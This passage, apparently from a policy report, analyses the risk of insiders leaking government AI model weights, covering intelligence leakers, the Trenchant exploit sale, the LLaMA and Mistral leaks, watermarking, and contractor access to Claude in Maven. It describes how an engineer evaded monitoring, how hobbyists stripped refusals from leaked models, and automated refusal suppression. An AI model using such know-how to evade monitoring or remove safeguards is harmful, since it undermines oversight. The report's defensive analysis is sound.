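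The volume of data did not stop Martin or Schulte. Martin took home as much data as 50 one-terabyte models would contain, and Schulte may have taken the equivalent of 34. Limits on outgoing network traffic can stretch an outsider's theft to months or years, but they don't prevent someone inside from walking out with a drive.

It is more worrying that, as far as the public record shows, no monitoring system caught any of the five copying material. The government found out in other ways. Manning confided in an online acquaintance, who told the authorities. Snowden's material appeared in the press and Schulte's on WikiLeaks, while Teixeira's spread from a private chat group across the internet. Investigators reportedly came upon Martin while looking for the source of the Shadow Brokers' tools.

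Some leaks may never be discovered, because a thief who sold a model to a foreign government would not publish it and the buyer would have good reason to keep quiet. The CIA's review of the Schulte case concluded that if a hostile state had received the tools and WikiLeaks had not published them, the agency might still not have known of the loss. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for 22 years before his arrest in 2001. The formula can allow for undiscovered leaks. If only one leak in five comes to light, the true r is five times the observed one, and the 0.25 per cent for all clearance holders becomes 1.2 per cent. Nobody knows the real fraction, because undiscovered leaks cannot be counted.

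Different controls might have stopped each of the five. Manning copied files onto rewritable discs, and the Pentagon restricted removable media on its classified network later that year. Snowden could use his administrator privileges alone, so the NSA introduced a two-person rule that requires a second administrator for sensitive operations. Martin carried material home for two decades. Exit searches and logs of large downloads might have stopped him sooner. Schulte copied backup files after a dispute at work, when his managers should have confirmed that his special permissions had been removed. Teixeira looked at intelligence unrelated to his job, and his supervisors noticed and warned him but did not remove his access.

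The two-person rule and the restriction on removable media also work well for model weights. A host can require two people to approve any export of the file and can disable the ports on the machines that store it. Limiting people's access to what they need for their work would have hampered Teixeira, but it is less useful here because someone who maintains a model needs to handle the whole file.

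Continuous vetting, the government's newest control, is an automated check of people's records between investigations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, estimates that for people in high-risk positions this check catches problem behaviour three years earlier than the old periodic reviews did, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter, or about 45,000 a year per million people. With one known leaker per million people a year, almost every alert must concern something else, such as a debt or an arrest. The same rate would produce about 23 alerts a year for 500 administrators, which a security office could follow up properly. But a check of outside records would probably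 have missed a man like Teixeira, whose warning signs were at his workplace.

### Why leaking a model is different

Manning and Snowden wanted the public to learn what the government was doing. Leaking a model's weights would be a poor way to do that, since nobody can read them and few people can run a large model. An official who thought a permissive model was dangerous could make the case better by leaking the contract, the test results or a few transcripts, which are all easier to take. Someone might still release the weights to prove what the model will do, or because they believe such models should belong to everyone. Past leaks to the press are little help in estimating how often that would happen.

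The other motives also apply to leaking a model. Teixeira's wish to impress his friends would apply best to a small model, because one with 20 billion parameters can run on a good gaming computer, while a one-terabyte model would be useless to a group of teenagers. Revenge or money could motivate someone to leak a model of any size. Money motivated none of the five, but it has motivated many spies.

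These considerations allow a rough correction to the rate of 13 leaks per million person-years in the invented example of 50,000 people with bulk access. Two of the five leakers wanted to expose wrongdoing, and removing that share of leaks leaves about 8 per million. If half of all leaks stay hidden, the rate doubles to 16 per million, and P over five years is about 4 per cent for 500 people and about 0.2 per cent for 30. Both the 50,000 and the half are guesses, but results of this order seem more believable than either 0.06 or 22 per cent.

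### The Trenchant case

The closest parallel to an insider stealing a government model is the case of Peter Williams, an Australian who ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds software weaknesses and builds exploits, which are programs that use those weaknesses to break into phones and computers. According to Lawfare, Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined Linchpin Labs, one of two companies that L3Harris bought and merged to form Trenchant, and rose to general manager.

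Over three years from 2022, Williams stole eight exploit components that his company meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he sold them to a Russian broker under several written contracts. The broker paid for each delivery in cryptocurrency and paid more for follow-on support. Prosecutors valued the sales at up to $4 million, of which Williams received about $1.3 million.

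The broker was Operation Zero, according to *Former L3Harris Trenchant boss jailed for selling hacking tools to Russian broker*. Operation Zero openly offers millions of dollars for ways into iPhones and Android phones, and says it resells them only to the Russian government and Russian companies. The Department of Justice said the stolen tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices, but it has not said publicly which devices or whether anyone used the tools. Williams admitted the thefts cost his employer $35 million. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker the same day, CyberScoop reported.

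Trenchant kept separate teams for different targets, such as Google's Chrome browser, so an ordinary developer would have seen only some of its products and found it harder to steal the rest. Williams, the general manager, oversaw all the teams. According to court papers, he had unrestricted "super-user" access to the company's protected network and moved the files out on a portable drive. In October 2024, more than two years after the first theft, Trenchant learned that one of its products had reached an unauthorised broker, and it put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry.

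The most relevant controls here are those that apply to bosses. If copying an exploit had required approval from a second person who didn't report to Williams, he would have needed an accomplice or a good excuse. An outside investigator would probably have looked at him sooner. His spending was also a classic warning sign that a review of his finances might have caught.

Much of the Trenchant case would carry over to a permissive model. The contractor held a secret digital product for the United States and its allies, and a senior employee already vetted for intelligence work sold it. He also sold support, and someone who stole model weights could do the same by explaining the model's architecture and delivering each new version. The buyer could also pay far less than the developer loses. Operation Zero agreed to pay at most $4 million for goods whose loss cost Trenchant $35 million.

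The main difference is how easily a thief can find a buyer. Brokers publish what they will pay for a way to hack an iPhone, so Williams could sell without first having to find a foreign intelligence officer. No broker is known to advertise prices for model weights, so a thief would have to approach a foreign government or a rival company and persuade it that the file was genuine. That probably deters some people, but it would deter fewer if a foreign intelligence service approached them first, as it does with many of the spies it recruits.

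Williams's case also shows how a single leak can produce a high rate in a small field. If 1,000 people (an invented figure) had held comparable positions at exploit companies for ten years, his case alone would amount to 100 leaks per million person-years, the same rate that Snowden's case gives for the NSA's administrators.

### Insiders at AI companies

The developer of a government model has its own copy, and many of the people who can access that copy have never needed a clearance. US clearances are generally open only to citizens. US prosecutors have recently charged two AI company employees, a Chinese national at Google and a Saudi national at OpenAI, and neither would normally have qualified for a clearance.

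Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Information Age's *Google engineer guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The documents described the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models, but did not include any model's weights. In December 2023, two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded them to his own computer. Google discovered the theft that month, roughly 19 months after it began, and prosecutors indicted him about three months later.

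Ding appears to have wanted a better career. He started copying documents while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, and he later set out to found his own AI company in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer had told the jury his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

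Chhabria let the theft convictions stand, although the evidence showed the thefts were "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* put it. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and about $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

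Ding was an unskilled thief, yet the company's monitoring missed him for a year and a half. According to the indictment, he evaded it by pasting the text into a notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those. Software that looks for known confidential files can miss a copy in a new format. This method would be much harder to use with model weights, because a terabyte of numbers doesn't fit in a notes program and its upload should stand out. Monitoring for bulk transfers is therefore a better control for weights than it was for Ding's documents.

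On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The company installed a camera, which filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television. FBI agents arrested him on October 9. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, he had been near the room about six times in September without authority to enter it and had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data.

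Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial will begin on January 20, 2027, before Judge Chhabria, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors have said that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and that the Saudi government booked him a one-way flight home, but they have not charged him with espionage. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse freed him on $1 million bail in late November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

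If the charge is true, the controls that mattered were physical: locks on meeting rooms, searches for hidden devices, and cameras. They worked fairly quickly, since OpenAI concluded that the device had been in place for only a few days. These controls don't protect model weights directly, but a recording of executives could reveal who looks after a model and how, which could help another insider or a foreign intelligence service.

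In a more ordinary case, xAI filed a lawsuit in August 2025 accusing an engineer of copying confidential files about Grok before leaving for OpenAI. People who change jobs in an industry as competitive as AI are tempted to take something with them. But an engineer who hopes to be useful to a new employer will usually want code and methods rather than the model itself, since no reputable company could openly run a rival's stolen model.

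Neither Ding's conviction nor the allegations against the two other engineers involve weights. This is only weak evidence that weight theft is rare, because the industry is young and few people can reach the weights. If, to use invented figures, 5,000 people at the leading developers could have copied weights over the past four years and none did, that would be 20,000 person-years without a theft. By a common statistical rule, the highest rate compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is 3 ÷ 20,000, or 150 thefts per million person-years. For 500 people over five years, P, the probability of at least one theft, could then be anything from almost zero to 31 per cent.

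## The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights

Outsiders who received model weights from a leading AI developer have released them to the public, though there is no known case of an employee doing so. The best-documented case is LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. Meta sent the weights to researchers it had approved, and about a week later anyone could download them. This is the largest public test of whether a developer can give weights to selected people and keep them from everyone else. A government model, however, would go to far fewer people, and an agency would vet them far more carefully.

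### How Meta distributed the weights

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, industry laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society, under a licence that allowed only noncommercial research. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at about a tenth of the size and could run on a single AI chip.

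Meta's vetting seems to have been light. Researchers applied through a Google Form, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023), and NZ Herald reported that applicants gave Meta an email address and downloaded the files once the company had vetted them. The Decoder cited numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta had asked few questions. The New York Times (2023) reported that 4,000 outside researchers received the model and that more than 100,000 requests soon followed. It is unclear how many of the 4,000 had the files before the leak.

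Before the release, Meta's chief legal officer, Jennifer Newstead, told chief executive Mark Zuckerberg that an open approach to AI could draw attention from regulators. As a compromise, Meta gave the complete weights to every researcher it approved. After that, its only protections were the licence and its record of whom it had sent the files to.

### The leak and Meta's response

On March 3, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights. A torrent lets people download a large file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central host to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone asked Meta, on the company's GitHub page, to add the torrent link. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had both versions, confirmed to the technology site The Verge that the leaked files matched the official ones.

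The person who leaked the weights mistakenly left their original download link in the torrent, which gave others a faster way to get the models. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who published his account as shawwn (2023), saw that the torrent would take more than 16 hours and found the link in the files that had already arrived. It still worked and downloaded the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, the four models total about 236 gigabytes, so the whole set would download in about 18 minutes.

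Presser told everyone about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes that night copying the models to a commercial storage service with free downloads, and pointed his download script there. He assumed thousands of people used it.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak, but said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Nellis reported in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* that the company had no plans to change its release strategy. Meanwhile, it was sending takedown requests, one of which was circulating in the first week, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. In a copyright notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's script, and GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, nearly all copies of his. The notice did not affect the torrent. It was also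 doubtful that copyright covered the weights, since a computer had produced them from text that mostly belonged to other people.

Three months later, on June 6, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, what it had done to prevent a leak and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers. They wanted answers by June 15. Meta doesn't seem to have published any. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science at a staff meeting that week.

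Meta in effect responded to the leak on July 18, when it released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted the licence, including businesses. According to Fortune (2024), Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, had pressed for a wide release because they thought it would improve the model faster and more cheaply. The leak had therefore given the public access to the original LLaMA 137 days before Meta released a better model for free.

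### What the leak caused

Within weeks of the leak, people were running LLaMA on laptops, training it to hold conversations and stripping out refusals. SemiAnalysis published a memo by a Google engineer that traced this "tremendous outpouring of innovation" to the leak. That gives the leak too much credit, because approved researchers did some of the most influential work:

| Development in 2023 | Who did it | Did it need the leak? |
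|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, software for running LLaMA on a laptop (March) | Georgi Gerganov, an independent programmer | No, but most of its early users probably did |
| Alpaca, a version that follows instructions (March) | Stanford researchers with Meta's approval | No |
| Vicuna, a chatbot (March) | Researchers at Berkeley and other universities | Apparently not, but most people who ran it did |
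| "Uncensored" chatbots (from April) | Hobbyists | Probably |

Gerganov's program made the models small enough to run on ordinary computers by storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16. On March 11, eight days after the leak, Willison (2023) reported running the 7-billion-parameter version, compressed to four gigabytes, on a MacBook.

Stanford researchers with approved access to LLaMA made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and they put a demonstration online. One of the researchers soon got Alpaca to explain how to dispose of a body without being caught, and the team took the demonstration down. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the team also held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta. The senators' letter cited Alpaca among the dangers of the leaked model, but Alpaca would have existed without the leak.

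Authorised work and the leak are harder to separate in Vicuna's case. To respect Meta's licence, its makers published only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's. Anyone with the original weights could add the differences to them and get the finished chatbot. If LLaMA had stayed with 4,000 researchers, the differences would have been useless to everyone else, but after the leak the precaution achieved very little.

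LLaMA had no trained refusals, because Meta had released it before the stage of training that would normally add them. When the senators asked for a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, ChatGPT declined to write it, but LLaMA complied. The first chatbots built on LLaMA did refuse some requests, because their makers had trained them on ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, a process known as distillation. Hobbyists such as Eric Hartford then deleted the refusals from the training examples and trained the models again, which took only some editing and a modest amount of computing.

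### Whether anyone did serious harm

No serious crime or attack has been publicly traced to the leaked weights, though many people expected one at the time. In The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The article also quoted the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who pointed out that people had been forecasting a wave of malicious use for some time without any documented cases. Three months later, the senators' best example of actual misuse was people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder.

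Several experts thought LLaMA changed little. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used spam filter, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, noted that a research institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released a better model openly. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was wary of unrestricted releases, said in July that the risks of open models so far were "relatively limited", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*. He was worried about the models that would exist in two or three years.

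The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University found a network of more than 1,000 fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT, because the operators had carelessly posted some of ChatGPT's refusals. This method would not have detected a network using raw LLaMA. But criminals already had alternatives to LLaMA. WormGPT, a chatbot sold to fraudsters that summer, was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021.

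The leak probably led to a good deal of petty abuse that nobody counted and to no large harm. This is only mildly reassuring about a government model, because LLaMA was roughly as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and could not have helped much with an attack even when it complied with a request.

### The Chinese military chatbot

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on a Llama model. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. According to Reuters, the researchers said ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. GovCon Exec's *Meta to Extend Large Language Models to Japan, More US Allies* later overstated the claim as performance on a level with GPT-4. The researchers had fine-tuned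 ChatBIT on about 100,000 military dialogues, a small number for this purpose, and it was unclear whether anyone had put it into service.

The leak probably had nothing to do with the researchers' work. They used a 13-billion-parameter version, and both the original LLaMA and Llama 2 came in that size. Their paper dates from June 2024, when Llama 2 had been free to download for 11 months. The leaked copy could have mattered only if they started with the original model, and even then they could have switched to a better model.

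ChatBIT is better evidence about usage policies. Meta's terms prohibited military use at the time, though it soon made an exception for the United States and its allies. The company called the Chinese army's use unauthorised but had no way to prevent it.

### Two other leaks

The leak of a model from Mistral, a French AI company, is a closer match for a government supplier. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that it answered much like Mistral's best commercial model, whose weights were not public. Within days, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had supplied the model so that a few selected customers could start work quickly.

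Mistral had only a few customers, compared with Meta's 4,000 researchers, but each customer had its own staff, so counting organisations understates the number of people who could leak the model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, took the leak lightly. He suggested on the model's page that the user who posted it might consider crediting Mistral, and he left the files up. Hobbyists converted the files back to a format suited to further training and built new models from them.

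NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images by subscription, lost its weights to intruders who broke into its code repositories in October 2022, days after it launched an image generator. The model and its source code soon appeared in a torrent on 4chan. NovelAI had not given the weights to anyone, so better vetting of recipients would not have prevented the leak. Hobbyists could easily use the model because it was a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. They averaged its weights with those of other Stable Diffusion versions, and many of the anime image models that people later shared contained traces of it.

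In all three cases the developer permanently lost control of the model. Takedown requests can still deter people who have a name and a project to protect, but an anonymous torrent has no maintainer to notify. According to a Reddit post reproduced in Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the maintainer of Heretic, a tool for stripping refusals from models, removed the project's altered Llama models after a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf.

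### What carries over to a government model

The number of recipients matters most. If each recipient has a one-in-4,000 chance of leaking the weights, the formula for insider leaks gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak with Meta's 4,000 researchers, 12 per cent with 500 recipients and 0.7 per cent with 30. One in 4,000 is a guess from a single case. It may be too low, since the LLaMA weights leaked within a week and others might have leaked them if the first person had not. For administrators with security clearances, it should be much too high. A developer who gives weights to thousands of people should expect a leak, even if nearly all the recipients are honest.

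The risk of a leak also depends on whether recipients get the model's files. GenAI.mil's users don't, so they can't share them in a torrent. The people comparable to the researchers who received LLaMA are the administrators who handle models such as Claude Gov. The senators had asked Meta why it didn't keep the files and offer access to LLaMA only through its own servers. Meta's reason was that researchers needed the files to study how the model worked, which few soldiers need to do.

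Developers can also protect weights by making copies traceable, which Meta did only by accident. Presser thought the company could identify the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with the links it had sent out. If Meta did this, it has never named anyone. A more careful leaker would have removed the link, so a developer who wants to trace copies should put an identifying mark in the weights.

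A developer can trace a leaked copy by giving each recipient a secret pattern of plus and minus ones, with one entry for each of n chosen weights. The developer multiplies the pattern by a tiny amount, ε, and adds the result to those weights in that recipient's copy, which changes the model's answers very little. If a copy turns up online, the developer subtracts the original weights from it, multiplies the difference by each recipient's pattern, entry by entry, and takes the average. The average is about ε for the recipient whose copy leaked and about zero for everyone else.

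Compressing the file adds random errors, but these largely cancel out over many weights. If the typical error is σ, the mark stands out from the noise by about

ε√n ÷ σ

standard deviations. Even if the errors are 100 times as large as the mark, one million marked weights give 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 standard deviations, which rules out a chance match among 4,000 recipients. Two recipients who averaged their copies would halve each mark, but 5 standard deviations would still be enough to suspect both.

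A watermark in a model's weights can identify which copy leaked but not who leaked it, so if 30 administrators share one installation, they are all suspects. The watermark does not survive distillation, because the new model has different weights. The developer also needs the leaked copy to check it, which is easy to get from a torrent but nearly impossible to get if a foreign intelligence service keeps the file to itself. Watermarks do not always deter leaks either. Mensch said Mistral's model was watermarked, but the customer's employee leaked it anyway, perhaps without knowing about the watermark.

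The clearest difference between the LLaMA leak and the theft of a government model is the threat of prison. No one is publicly known to have faced charges over LLaMA or the Mistral model, and a researcher who broke Meta's licence risked little more than a lawsuit and trouble with a university. A contractor who took a government model home could face up to ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret and, if the material was classified, further charges under the Espionage Act. Jack Teixeira received 15 years for his leaks and Joshua Schulte 40 years, most of it for leaking the CIA's hacking tools. Penalties this severe would probably have deterred someone who wanted to leak a model as a favour to 4chan users, though they did not deter Teixeira, whose motive was much the same. They do less to deter a spy who expects never to be caught.

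The last difference is who could run the model. LLaMA spread fast because hobbyists could run it at home and improve it. Among government models, only the small ones meant for vehicles or field laptops would spread that way.

### How Meta distributes its models now

Meta went on releasing Llama weights for about two years after Llama 2. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race* reports that by mid-2025, executives in Meta's AI division had discussed "de-investing" in Llama and using closed models from competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though a spokesperson said the company remained committed to Llama. The pressure to change course was commercial, since Meta was falling behind, and the 2023 leak doesn't seem to have played a part.

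Meta's leading models now belong to a newer family called Muse. Meta launched the first of them in April 2026 but did not release the weights, so nobody outside the company received a file they could pass on. The public could use the model through Meta's app and website, and selected partners could send it requests from their own software. Meta said only that it hoped to open later versions.

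## Access through contractors and system integrators

Few soldiers or analysts deal with an AI developer directly. Most use a program that a contractor built, which sends their questions to a model on someone else's servers. Every company in this chain has staff who can use the model or let others use it, so this route mainly spreads access. The weights can also spread if a contractor holds a copy.

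### From the developer to the user

The company in the middle is usually a system integrator, a contractor that combines other firms' products into one working system. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, does this for the Pentagon. When an analyst types a question into such a platform, the integrator's software checks which data the analyst may see and fetches the relevant parts. It adds system instructions, standing text that sets out the model's role and what it should avoid. It then sends everything to the model, usually on a cloud company's servers, and logs the answer. A programme office, the Pentagon staff who manage the system's contract, approves the models and the users. Subcontractors build parts of the system.

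| Link | Can send requests | Can change settings or instructions | Sees logs | Could pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Only to its own copy | Only by supplying a new model | No | Its own copy of the weights |
| Cloud host | Its administrators | Filters, network limits | Usage, possibly prompts | Weights and access |
| Integrator | Its engineers and software | System instructions, tools, data sources | Usually prompts and answers | Access, including the platform's keys |
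| Programme office | Its staff | Through orders to the integrator | Through audits | Access, by approving more users |
| Subcontractors | Staff with accounts or keys | In the parts they build | For those parts | Access |
| Users | Yes | Rarely | Their own history | Answers or a shared login |

The developer's row is based on findings by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California about Claude Gov. The other rows describe the usual arrangement, because most contracts are secret. A row for OpenAI would probably show more control, since the company says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards on classified work.

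Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before it goes into use. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported from a court filing that after the tests, the company has no "kill switch" and cannot see how the model is used. When reporters later asked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether Claude had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, according to The Intercept.

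Access could leak unnoticed most easily through the integrator. Its platform normally signs in to the model with a key, a long password that identifies the platform but not the person using it. The host therefore relies on the integrator to know who made each request. Anyone who copied the key and could reach the same network could send requests without identifying themselves.

The contracts also extend permitted use beyond government staff. The "all lawful uses" term that the Pentagon proposed to Anthropic in autumn 2025 covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. An engineer at a small subcontractor may therefore be an intended user of a permissive model, and nobody has published the number of such users.

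### Claude in Maven

The best-documented example of this chain is Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir's software, on an Amazon cloud cleared for secret material. Claude Gov became available on partner platforms in March 2025. A contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon's main contractor contained the terms of service for this work.

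By early 2026 Claude was deeply embedded in Maven. The system used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven was finding targets in Iran and ranking them in real time.

On February 27, after the dispute over contract terms, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. A March 5 Pentagon memorandum set a 180-day limit, which expired on September 1.

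Civilian agencies quickly cut off access to Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, Treasury staff lost it within about a week, and the Department of Homeland Security's leaders told staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. These agencies probably used Claude mostly as a separate service that an administrator could switch off.

The Pentagon took much longer. Even before the order, sources quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) expected the military to need at least three months to put an equally powerful tool on its classified networks. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take over a month just to start moving off the products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Officials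 had meanwhile begun testing rival models with 25 "power users", a trial that Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) described as continuing through the spring. The Marine Corps was an exception. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine colonel said on March 20 that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

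Accounts differ on how the removal ended. On September 10, nine days past the 180-day limit, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had moved "months ago". In October the BBC reported, citing its own sources, that the Pentagon was still using Claude after the phase-out date. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) notes that Sankar was speaking as a military contractor.

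Michael and Sankar both had reason to describe a smooth transition, and outsiders cannot inspect a classified network. But even by Michael's account, the work was unfinished when the deadline passed, so the BBC's report is credible at least for September. The accounts may also differ partly because people are referring to different models. The court noted news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

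Replacing Claude took a long time because the prompts and workflows around a model are fitted to it, and engineers have to rewrite and retest them for a new one. The new model also needs its own security approval before it can run on a classified network. Meanwhile, the military was using Claude in a war. Contractors also had to work out where Claude was in use. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products with "Anthropic-assisted work product" built in. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the ban covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, a much narrower reading than the one Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced.

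Removing a model from a platform takes more work than removing a person's access. If Palantir found that an engineer was sharing a login, it could close the account the same day without touching the workflows. The Maven case is more worrying if the fault is in the model itself. If testers had discovered in March that Claude Gov would give any user detailed help with something it should refuse, the Pentagon would have had to choose between keeping a faulty model for months and losing a tool it was using in combat. Anthropic also can't check from outside whether each host has deleted its copy of the weights.

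The Pentagon now wants several models on its systems at once, and Michael said that Maven's users had come to like newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. Having a substitute already in place should make the next withdrawal of a model quicker, but running several models also means more developers, hosts and keys to look after.

### OpenAI's engineers in military units

According to The Intercept, the February 27 text of OpenAI's classified contract has the company embed engineers with the military to help government employees install and use its system. The engineers may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region.

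Embedding the developer's engineers partly solves the problem that left Amodei unable to answer questions about the airstrike, because they can watch how soldiers use the model. An engineer who saw misuse would still need permission to report it and someone to report it to. The contract's redacted "System Oversight" section might cover this.

Engineers at a command could also carry knowledge back. Classified prompts would have to stay on classified systems, but an engineer can remember that the model keeps refusing questions about munitions, or which rewording gets an answer. The Pentagon wants some of this knowledge to flow back, and its 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all provide for sharing information in both directions. The companies may receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats, and the stated aims include "iterative refinement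 of frontier AI models". The contracts don't show which datasets or briefings the companies have received.

This flow affects how models are trained to behave more than who can use them. A few dozen embedded engineers would add few users, but a developer could use one good test set to find exactly where its model is too cautious for soldiers. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the closeness of the work "casts some doubt" on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. Her worry is fair, although a developer can equally use a test set to check that a model still refuses what it should.

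### Contractors' own permissive models

A contractor can bypass the developer by starting from an open-weight model. The contractor then holds the weights, decides what the model refuses, and can install it wherever the customer wants.

Scale AI, a company best known for preparing training data, did this with Defense Llama in November 2024. It fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on military doctrine and the law of war, among other material, and offered the result only inside government-controlled systems. Scale doesn't seem to have published any refusal rates. One of its advertisements showed the model suggesting guided bombs for destroying a concrete building, so it evidently answers some questions about targeting. (Weapons experts told The Intercept that the advice was worthless.)

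EdgeRunner AI has published figures showing that its basic 20-billion-parameter model refused nearly every question on the veterans' test and answered only 3.0 per cent. FitzGerald and colleagues also tested two models that were more permissive. EdgeRunner Medium, made from a 24-billion-parameter model by Mistral, answered 63.7 per cent of the questions and refused 33.8 per cent. The team didn't test Mistral's original, so the fine-tuning may have contributed little to this result. The team also used an automated tool to suppress the 20-billion-parameter model's refusals. The modified model answered 69.5 per cent and lost only about 2 per cent of its performance on military tasks.

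A version pushed further answered 93 per cent of the questions but did 14 per cent worse on military tasks. FitzGerald and colleagues concluded that the long-term answer was a military model whose later training never included the unwanted refusals. They would keep other safety behaviours, such as those against impersonating people or revealing personal information.

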